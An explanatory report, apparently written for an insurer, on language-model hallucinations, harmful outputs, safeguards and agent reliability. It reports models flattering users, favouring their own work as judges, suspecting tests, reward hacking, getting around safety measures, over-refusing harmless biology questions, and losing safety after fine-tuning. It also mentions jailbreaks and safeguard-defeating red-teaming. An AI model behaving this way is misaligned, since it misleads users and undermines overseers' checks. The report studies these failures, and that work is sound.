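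This pattern fits the theory that one-off facts cause errors, and it bears on premise 2. If a fact's rarity matters more than its field, a company entering a new domain doesn't necessarily need training data for the whole domain. It needs to find the questions that depend on obscure facts and give the model documents that answer them. For an insurer, such questions would include most of those about an individual customer's policy.

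Better models reduced the hallucination rate even without search. GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8% with reasoning switched off, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5, and switching reasoning on lowered GPT-5.2's rate to 53.8%. Longer reasoning did not consistently lower the rate. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% with low reasoning effort, 33.5% with medium effort and 25.7% with high effort.

In long conversations outside programming, the models tended to hallucinate more in later replies, partly because they reused their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first reply appeared again later. In programming, the hallucination rate fell in later replies, probably because the user's requests became narrower.

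### Which weaknesses have faded?

The strongest evidence of improvement comes from repeating old experiments with new models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) of Stanford retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the results and estimated how much of the original effect remained by September 2026. They called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less remained.

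By that standard, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger. The expired ones include miscounting letters, overlooking facts in the middle of long texts, and giving up a correct answer when the user objects.

Invented references show the clearest fall. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same requests to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely made up a reference. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate for the leading models as "at or approaching zero". The "expired" label alone would be weaker evidence, because it would be consistent with a rate of 11%, a fifth of the original. Some models still invent references.

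By contrast, *GhostCite* (2026) reports that all 13 models it tested invented references when asked for citations in various research fields, at rates from 14% to 95%. It appeared in February, so it can't cover GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, and its requests were different too. Queen and Zou also list invented software packages and hallucinations about specialised subjects as weakened rather than expired. The near-zero rate for literature reviews may therefore not apply to a firm's own field, or to the cheaper model it may be using.

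Better models haven't yet stopped false references from spreading. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, describes a study of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. These figures, like counts of invented citations in court, depend on how many people use the models and how many check the output. The fabricated references in papers published in early 2026 also came from models of 2025 or earlier.

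One of the three findings that grew stronger is that models adjust their praise of a piece of work to what the user seems to think of it. But six of the 11 findings about flattery and deception expired, so it would be wrong to say that models have become more flattering in general. For an insurer, adjusting praise to the user's opinion matters when a claims handler asks a model to review a decision the handler already favours.

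Evidence that models prefer their own work when they act as judges has also grown stronger. This bias could distort any test in which one model grades others. In HalluHard, for instance, an OpenAI model judged the answers, though Claude still got the best result with search.

### Old models in new papers

Many published studies test models that are already out of date. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old (nearly 16 months) when the results appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the publications tested models that were at least a year old. Queen and Zou found that most of the effects they tested had disappeared or substantially weakened within 15 months of publication, so by the time a study appears, the fault it describes can be largely gone from newer models.

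Turner gives the example of an April 2026 paper that reported doctoral students outperforming generative AI on long-answer questions. The researchers had used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The result may be correct for that model, but it is weak evidence about the models available to students in 2026. The same caution applies to the HalluHard scores, which are for models about a year old.

### Errors in ordinary use

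Developers can measure errors on the kinds of questions their customers ask, which outsiders rarely see. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5 made about 45% fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on web-search questions resembling real traffic. According to the paper, such comparisons can reflect changes in the model's instructions and tools as well as in the model itself.

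A relative reduction also leaves out the actual hallucination rate. A fall from 20% to 11% and a fall from 2% to 1.1% are both 45% reductions, but they would matter very differently to a customer.

### Questions about the news

News is a hard test because the facts change daily and false reports circulate alongside true ones. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the EBU (the association of European public broadcasters), reports a test in which journalists from 22 organisations assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The test covered 18 countries and 14 languages.

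About 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, according to the newsletter Popular Information. This figure is much broader than a hallucination rate because it includes missing context and failure to separate opinion from fact. Sourcing was the most common problem and was serious in 31% of answers. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants averaged about 17%, assuming each assistant answered the same number of questions. Of the direct quotations in the answers, 12% were inaccurate.

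More alarmingly, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that 90% of chatbot answers about the 2026 American midterm elections were flawed. But it also counts a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet as a flaw, so a factually accurate answer can fail on either ground.

A narrower test shows no steady decline. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asks chatbots about false claims spreading online and records how often they repeat them. Its *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) gives a rate of 35%, up from 18% a year earlier. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives just over 28% for January 2026. The trend is rough because the claims and chatbots change between tests, and the January test used only ten claims. Still, models improved considerably on other tests over the same period. NewsGuard's results may differ because chatbots increasingly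 search the web, where they can find the same false claims repeated on many sites.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked at more ordinary questions in October 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then marked the answers to 22 questions on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions.

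The chatbots were often wrong about when or where a rule applied. Some presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differed between its four nations. Twenty-two questions are too few to establish a general error rate, but asking them repeatedly revealed inconsistencies that a single test would have missed. An insurer would face the same problems whenever it revised a policy or sold different versions in different regions. Searching its documents would help only if the system found the version that applied to that customer on that date.

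## Can harmful outputs be eliminated?

Reducing hallucinations does not remove the second half of premise 4, because a model can harm someone without saying anything false. Harmful outputs fall into two groups that need different defences. In ordinary use, the user means no harm but the reply hurts them, such as by giving bad medical advice, encouraging a delusion or praising a reckless plan. In misuse, the model helps someone who wants to hurt other people.

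A model can usually deal with misuse by refusing. Refusing works much less well in ordinary use, because a person in distress may need a kind reply that directs them to a doctor or a helpline. The danger can also be hard to detect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of risky conversations in which the user's intent is typically not clear from any single message.

Training can itself make a model harmful in ordinary use. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company blamed the problem partly on training that rewarded replies users had liked. The problem persists. Queen and Zou found that models now adjust their praise to the user's opinion more than they used to.

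For an insurer, ordinary use is a bigger worry than deliberate misuse. Few people will ask its assistant about weapons, but a customer with chest pains might ask whether to get approval before going to hospital.

### Layers of defence

Developers begin with post-training. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes detailed guides to good and bad replies, which the company uses to teach the model and track its behaviour before and after release. More than 170 experts in psychiatry, psychology and medicine took part in that work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

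A system prompt adds written instructions to the start of every conversation. A company can change it in minutes, which isn't possible with post-training. Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat product, because the model sometimes agreed with users that self-harm helped them cope.

Filters are separate AI systems that check requests and replies and block those they classify as dangerous. OpenAI filters conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in two stages. A fast filter picks out conversations on those subjects, and a slower model then checks them and blocks what it classifies as dangerous.

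The last layer is account monitoring, which can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. OpenAI may restrict or ban an account after reviewing it. Companies also give vetted customers more freedom. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in security or biomedicine can apply for Mythos, while everyone else gets Fable.

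How well the layers work together depends on whether they fail on the same requests. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests and a filter misses 1%. If the failures are unrelated, one harmful request in 2,000 gets past both. If the model complies with every request that the filter misses, one in 100 does. Some overlap is likely, because two AI systems may both misclassify the same conversation as harmless. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's filters sometimes let content through because they underestimate its severity.

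The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had defeated the safeguards of every system it tested, though this had become much harder for some of them.

### What the 2026 system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on a model's testing, published at the model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 16 areas of its usage policy in seven languages. The testers sent single requests that were harmful or suggested the user was at risk, and also had a second model play a user through whole conversations.

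The table below gives the share of cases in which Fable 5.1 responded badly. The first column is for the model with no system prompt, accessed through the API that other companies use to build their own products. The second is for claude.ai with its system prompt. Anthropic left its filters and monitoring out of both tests.

| Test | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, all 16 areas | 5.33% | 0.47% |
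| Single requests, disordered eating | 4.31% | 0.57% |
| Single requests, suicide and self-harm | 0.70% | 0% |
| Single requests, child safety | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Whole conversations, suicide and self-harm | 40% | 6% |
| Whole conversations, child safety | 16% | 0% |

The testers chose every case for its risk, so these figures do not measure an ordinary user's chance of getting a harmful reply. The 40% figure also has a margin of error of 14 points. Some of the faults Anthropic's experts noted in these conversations were fairly mild, such as agreeing with a user's fears about seeking help in a reply that still urged them to seek it.

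Even so, whole conversations failed far more often than single replies. One bad reply can make a whole conversation count as a failure, and the experts also saw the model relax a limit it had set earlier. OpenAI has said it is working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations.

The system prompt cut the overall failure rate to less than a tenth. An insurer that builds its assistant through the API doesn't get the claude.ai prompt, so it has to write and test its own. Anthropic advises such customers to add safeguards wherever their users may be in distress.

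Newer models are not always safer. Through the API, Fable 5.1 responded badly to 5.33% of single harmful requests, compared with 3.06% for Fable 5, released three months earlier. Anthropic's previous release, Claude Opus 5, had a rate of 3.66%. Most of the gap between it and Fable 5.1 came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 often refused the request but then gave details meant to make drug use less dangerous, which the strict grading counted as a failure. On claude.ai, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 did equally well.

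The June release had a similar problem. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and largely fixed this by changing the claude.ai system prompt. A company that moves its own product to a newer model therefore can't assume its old safety results still hold.

### Harm in real traffic

Tests of this kind overstate the rate of harm in everyday use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its mental health tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic."

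The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how often users show signs of distress. About 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages showed explicit signs of suicidal intent. For psychosis or mania, the figures were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. These figures measure how often a bad reply could do the most damage, not how often ChatGPT gives one.

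If 0.05% of a billion daily messages are suicide-related, the model receives 500,000 of them a day. The number of bad replies depends on how often it answers these messages badly. In OpenAI's test of hard cases, GPT-5 broke the company's guidelines on 9% of suicide-related prompts after the October update. The same rate in everyday use would mean 45,000 bad replies a day, while a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 500. The distress estimates aren't enough to determine which rate is closer to the real one.

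Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose the software that looks for signs of psychosis wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000. That would add 0.01 percentage points to the estimate, as much as OpenAI's whole figure for psychosis and mania.

The reported improvement also depends on how it is measured. On the test prompts, the failure rate fell from 23% to 9% for suicide, a relative drop of 61%, and from 73% to 8% for psychosis, a relative drop of 89%. Experts who assessed the replies found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than with GPT-4o. All of these figures show an improvement, but a buyer should not treat any one of them as its size.

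Agents can do harm through their actions, as the airline agents in the Princeton study did when they charged the wrong amount. OpenAI measured misbehaviour in conditions closer to real work by having GPT-6 Sol redo 50,319 coding tasks drawn from its own staff's use, with software labelling any misbehaviour. The model received 42 flags for serious misbehaviour, or 0.083% of tasks, against 66 for its predecessor. Its reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 4.76% of the tasks, so it may have behaved better than usual in some of them. But the improvement was about the same size when OpenAI excluded tasks in which any of the models it compared showed signs of suspecting a test.

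Anthropic directly monitors its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model getting around safety measures or starting other agents without permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. The two companies' rates are not comparable, since one task can involve hundreds of responses.

Even a tiny rate of harmful replies produces many of them at a large enough scale. If a model gives one harmful reply in a million and answers a billion messages a day, it gives 1,000 harmful replies a day. An insurer whose assistant uses the same model and sends a million replies a year would expect one a year. The developer therefore has a daily problem that most of its customers will rarely see, and few of them could measure the rate from their own records.

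### What a filter costs

A filter that catches more harmful requests usually blocks more harmless ones. Suppose that 1,000 of 10 million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. It misses 10 harmful requests and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. About ten of every eleven requests it blocks are harmless, even though the filter is accurate, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one.

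The table compares this filter with a stricter one and with a two-stage system, in which the strict filter runs first and a slower model reviews everything the filter flags. This model recognises 99% of the harmful requests and clears 99% of the harmless ones.

| Defence | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 0 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 10 | About 10,000 |
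| Stricter: catches 99.9%, wrongly blocks 1% | 1 | About 100,000 |
| Strict filter, then a reviewing model | 11 | About 1,000 |

The second stage removes nearly all the wrongful blocks, but the two stages together miss ten more harmful requests than the strict filter alone. The slower model reads only about 1% of the traffic, which helps explain why a company would accept the extra complexity. The calculation assumes that the slower model is as accurate on flagged requests as on others, though flagged requests are likely to be the hardest to judge.

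Wrongful blocks are also spread unevenly across domains. If 100,000 of the 10 million requests concern biology and all 10,000 of the first filter's wrongful blocks fall on them, the filter wrongly blocks one biology request in ten and no others. A firm that uses the model to code medical records would then have a much worse product than a firm that uses it to answer software questions.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that a precise filter would take weeks or months longer to build. The system passed blocked queries to a less capable model, so most users still got an answer.

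The effect on outside tests was large. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the model refused about 35%. The filter had labelled ordinary science questions as biology or cybersecurity.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to spell out more harmless uses that it should allow, then retrained it. The number of biology queries passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%, and most of the benefit went to everyday health questions and clinical work. Professional virology, toxicology and drug research stayed blocked for general users. Anthropic expects the filter to keep blocking some harmless requests, because it deliberately blocks requests that are close to dangerous ones even when they are very probably harmless.

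An outside test of GPT-6 Astra showed the same trade-off. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent requests that it thought the system should refuse, along with harmless ones. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the first group, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%.

Training a model also involves a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and helping with legitimate ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests without the extra safeguards, the model helped with legitimate security work most often and refused malicious requests least often of all the models Anthropic evaluated.

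The trade-off is not fixed, however, because a model that understands requests better can refuse more harmful ones and fewer harmless ones. OpenAI reports that Astra did both across its general safety tests. The gain in biology may have come partly from better understanding and partly from greater caution, but the SecureBio figures don't show how much each contributed.

### New domains and languages

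Safety training teaches a model about the harms its developers had in mind. A test about drugs, weapons and self-harm would not catch an insurance assistant that talks customers out of valid claims, or one that tells a bereaved family to cancel a policy they still need. Someone who knows insurance has to list such harms, write examples of good replies and judge the results, so Premise 2 applies to safety as well as to skill.

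OpenAI's ordinary rules were not strict enough for teenagers, so it wrote separate standards on matters such as eating disorders, emotional dependence and age-restricted goods, and built them into Astra's post-training. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories OpenAI tested. General progress might have produced some of that gain, but the model could not have learned from it which rules apply to a 15-year-old.

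Models can also be less safe in some languages. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little text online as in widely used ones, even when users were not trying to get it. Those models are old, and newer ones handle many more languages well, so the gap has probably narrowed.

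Published averages can hide where harmful outputs remain. Anthropic combines its results for Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. If each language had the same number of requests, a failure rate of 5.33% could mean about 5% in every language, or about 37% in one and none in the other six. An insurer with customers who write in Swahili or Bengali can learn very little from such an average, because the tests did not include those languages.

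### Safety lost through fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a model on ordinary work examples can unintentionally weaken the model's safety training. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that safety training shaped, and these examples include almost no cases where the model should refuse, so it learns to comply with each request.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it comply with more harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and then sent them harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with more than 30% of them, up from roughly 5% before fine-tuning, and Meta's Llama 2 complied with about 16%, up from under 1%.

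Later work found that a narrow flaw in the training examples can have much wider effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers containing undisclosed security holes. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions that the original model answered normally. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026. The examples in the study were harmful, but a company might not notice such flaws in its own records. An insurer whose past decisions include many unjustified refusals has some reason to worry, though the experiment did not involve anything like insurance claims.

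Limiting the damage seems to take fairly little data. Bianchi and colleagues found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) that adding a few hundred safety examples to the fine-tuning data, about 3% of the total, made models substantially safer. Adding too many made the models refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous. OpenAI researchers found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred good examples could also repair an already damaged model.

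At the rates in the earlier example, 300 safety cases would take experts 150 hours and cost $15,000, on top of the $100,000 for the insurer's 2,000 claims. The insurer would also have to repeat its safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, because system cards describe models as the developer released them. Retrieval and written instructions don't change the weights, which is another reason to try them first. Filters that run outside the model also keep working after fine-tuning, if the provider applies them to customers' fine-tuned versions.

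### Is zero possible?

Two mathematical results suggest that no defence can be complete. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) proves that if training makes a harmful behaviour rare without removing it, some input can make it likely. The proof assumes that the model behaves like a mixture of harmful and harmless sources of text, and that inputs can be long enough. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that there are models no efficient input filter can protect. This proof depends on the filter having less computing power than the model, as companies' filters normally do.

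Both results are about the worst case. They matter for misuse, where someone may search for it, but they don't show how often an insurer's customers would come across it by accident.

Ambiguity is a more practical obstacle. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* notes that users' intentions are often unclear and that the right response is not always obvious. Suppose 1,000 people ask how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Most are nurses, or parents whose child has got into the medicine cabinet, but a few may be thinking of hurting themselves. If they all use the same words, a system that sees only those words has to treat them alike, even though a plain answer could harm a few of them and a refusal could harm a child.

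A careful reply can reduce both risks by giving the number of a poison helpline and asking what has happened. But the system can't remove these risks by abstaining, as it can avoid a hallucination when it doesn't know a fact, so premise 4 is stronger for harmful outputs than for hallucinations. More context would help the system tell these people apart. OpenAI has begun to combine warning signs from a user's separate conversations, which requires keeping track of very private information. An insurer's assistant may have no earlier conversations to use, because many customers write only when something has gone wrong.

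## How do small error rates add up over long tasks, and what does checking fix?

Most of the error rates so far cover a single answer or a short job. An agent that settles a complicated insurance claim might take 100 steps, such as opening files, comparing dates, adding up invoices and looking up clauses. If it has a 99% chance of getting each step right, mistakes on different steps are unrelated, and any mistake spoils the result, its chance of settling the claim correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To settle 99% of such claims correctly, it would need to make no more than about one mistake per 10,000 steps.

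This calculation works like pass^k, but it multiplies success rates across different steps instead of repeated attempts. Its assumptions are often too pessimistic. Mistakes tend to cluster, so an agent that misreads one policy may get ten steps wrong on that claim and none on the next. Agents can also notice and fix their mistakes. If the insurer's agent fixes nine out of ten before they do any damage, its effective error rate falls to 0.1% per step, and it settles about 90% of claims correctly.

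### Time horizons

METR, which ran the programming trials described earlier, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long skilled people take. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%.

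A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish much faster. The people METR hires are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. A colleague who knew the project might need much less.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's results from November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

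The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than the 27-hour figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so the 27 hours could become 12 or 62.

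A model with a 50% success rate can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From 50% to 99%

Few insurers would accept an agent that fails half the time, so they need to know how long a task it can do at a higher success rate. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, proposed a simple way to estimate this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have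 a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

If T50 is the 50% horizon, the horizon at success rate p is:

T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For a 50% horizon of 27 hours, this gives about 8.7 hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%.

Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, k, lets the failure rate change during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, and Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that this was probably right. He puts the typical value for AI agents at about 0.6. With the new curve, the fraction ln(p)/ln(0.5) is raised to the power 1/k.

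| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

A failure rate that falls as a task goes on makes the short horizons worse, because failures are then concentrated near the start, where even short tasks are exposed to them.

METR publishes 80% horizons, which are a partial test of both versions. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord's first paper, and those for GPT-5 from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

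| Model | METR's 50% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | 80%, constant rate | 80%, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes | 21 minutes |

The constant rate does better for the older model and much worse for the newer one. But the test is weak because METR reads both horizons from the same fitted curve. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

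Estimates of the 99% horizon are little better than guesses. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit about equally well, with each doing better on seven models. Yet according to Ord, METR's curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, which would turn the 1.4 minutes above into about half an hour.

Task length may also be a poor guide to difficulty when tasks are short. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Ord's 23-minute estimate lies in that range, so the exact number of minutes means little.

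A mix of easy and hard tasks would produce a falling failure rate even if agents never recovered from their mistakes. Suppose an agent completes 90% of easy one-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones, for an average of 50%. If its failure rate for each kind of task stayed constant, it would complete 81% of easy two-hour tasks and 1% of hard ones. The average would be 41%, well above the 25% that Ord's original model predicts.

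People's success rates fall more slowly still. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and on more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. If their failure rate were constant, they would have succeeded on only 6% of the 12-hour tasks. People may be better than models at recovering from mistakes, but the difference could also come from combining results from people of different abilities.

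These curves give a rough estimate of how long reliability lags behind capability. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% horizon. If they do, and horizons double every 3.6 months, agents would do 27-hour tasks at 99% reliability about 22 months after they first did them at 50%, assuming a constant failure rate, or about three years after if k is 0.6. Agents would eventually do any particular task reliably, but there would always be longer tasks that they could do only half the time.

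### Horizons outside software

METR's main tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because the models misread the screen. Those ratios come from older models, and computer use has improved quickly since. METR also mentions a set of freelance programming jobs in which price, a rough guide to the hours a job takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed.

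In November METR added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models are improving, though, and on test design they went from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" with Claude Opus 5.5.

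Real work seems harder than benchmark tasks of the same length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers jobs that the company's researchers gave to agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours without help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding jobs for the software that runs finished models.

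*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such results with forecasts that extend METR's chart. At 80% success, the horizon in OpenAI's own work was 33 times shorter than the forecast for the same model, and Google's was 41 times shorter. Naam's figures imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

Naam's comparison is a useful warning against applying METR's 27-hour figure to office work, but part of the gap may come from requests that nobody could complete. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and it might manage that only on very short tasks.

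### Retries and votes

Trying again is the simplest remedy when a test can detect success. An agent with a 50% chance on each attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five if the attempts are independent, but often they aren't. If an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, never succeeds on another third and has an even chance on the rest, much as METR found for GPT-5, five attempts raise its success rate from 50% to only about 66%.

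When no test exists, the insurer can run the model several times and take the most common answer. If three independent attempts are each right 90% of the time, all three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time, so a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. Running the model three times also triples the cost.

Errors that repeat across attempts reduce or remove the gain from voting. If the model gets the same 10% of claims wrong every time, the vote is right 90% of the time, the same as a single attempt. If the model still averages 90% but always gets the same 5% of claims wrong and makes its other errors at random, a majority vote of three is right 94.2% of the time, and no number of votes can raise that above 95%. Voting also lowers accuracy on yes-or-no questions that the model usually gets wrong. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, a majority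 of three is right only 35% of the time.

### A million steps without a mistake

Voting on each step, instead of on the finished job, can stop errors from adding up. Meyerson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

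The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, along with the current position, the previous move and a strategy. Their software kept asking for the same move until one answer was three votes ahead. It threw out replies that were too long or badly formatted, because these were signs of confused reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

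The mathematics is that of a gambler who plays until one side is ahead. If each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, the chance that the wrong answer first gets k votes ahead is:

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

For a model that gets 0.2% of moves wrong, the results over the whole puzzle would be:

| Lead required | Wrong moves expected | Chance of a perfect solution |
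|---|---|---|
| One vote (a single reply) | About 2,100 | Practically zero |
| Two votes | About 4 | 1.5% |
| Three votes | About 0.008 | 99.2% |

Using three votes instead of one roughly triples the cost and turns certain failure into near-certain success. But the puzzle suits this method unusually well, because it divides into tiny steps, each with one correct answer that the model can work out from the information given, and because the researchers supplied the strategy. An insurance claim doesn't divide so neatly, and if the model gets the insurer's meaning of "sudden" damage wrong, it will probably repeat the error in every vote.

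### Separate checkers and tests

A second model can review the first one's work. Suppose the insurer's system decides 100,000 claims and gets 2% wrong. A checking model catches 80% of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct decisions. Uncaught errors fall from 2,000 to 400, but staff have to review 6,500 flagged claims, about three-quarters of which were decided correctly.

A checker will catch fewer errors if it has the same blind spots as the model it reviews. It may also be biased, since Queen and Zou found that models' preference for their own work has grown stronger. A checker from another company may help, as may one with different information, such as the original invoices.

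Software tests don't share a model's misunderstandings in this way, but they check only what their writers thought of. METR says agents' measured performance drops substantially when reviewers judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR's staff also search automatically scored runs for reward hacking. Software and people flag suspicious runs, which several people then review.

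### Formal proof

A formal proof can show that a property holds in every case, for example that a program never reads memory it shouldn't. Someone states the property in a precise language, a model writes the proof, and a small, well-tested program checks each step. If the model hallucinates a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again, so an unreliable model can still be used to write proofs as long as the checker is reliable.

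Until recently, proving code correct took too much expert labour for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, after fixing bugs it found in some of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes one such library, for RISC-V chips. The proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

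The proof in that example holds only within stated limits. It doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or wrong results that cause no crash. An insurer could use the same method to prove that its payment software never pays more than a policy's limit, but not to prove that a customer's pipe burst suddenly, because that depends on what happened to the pipe and what "suddenly" means.

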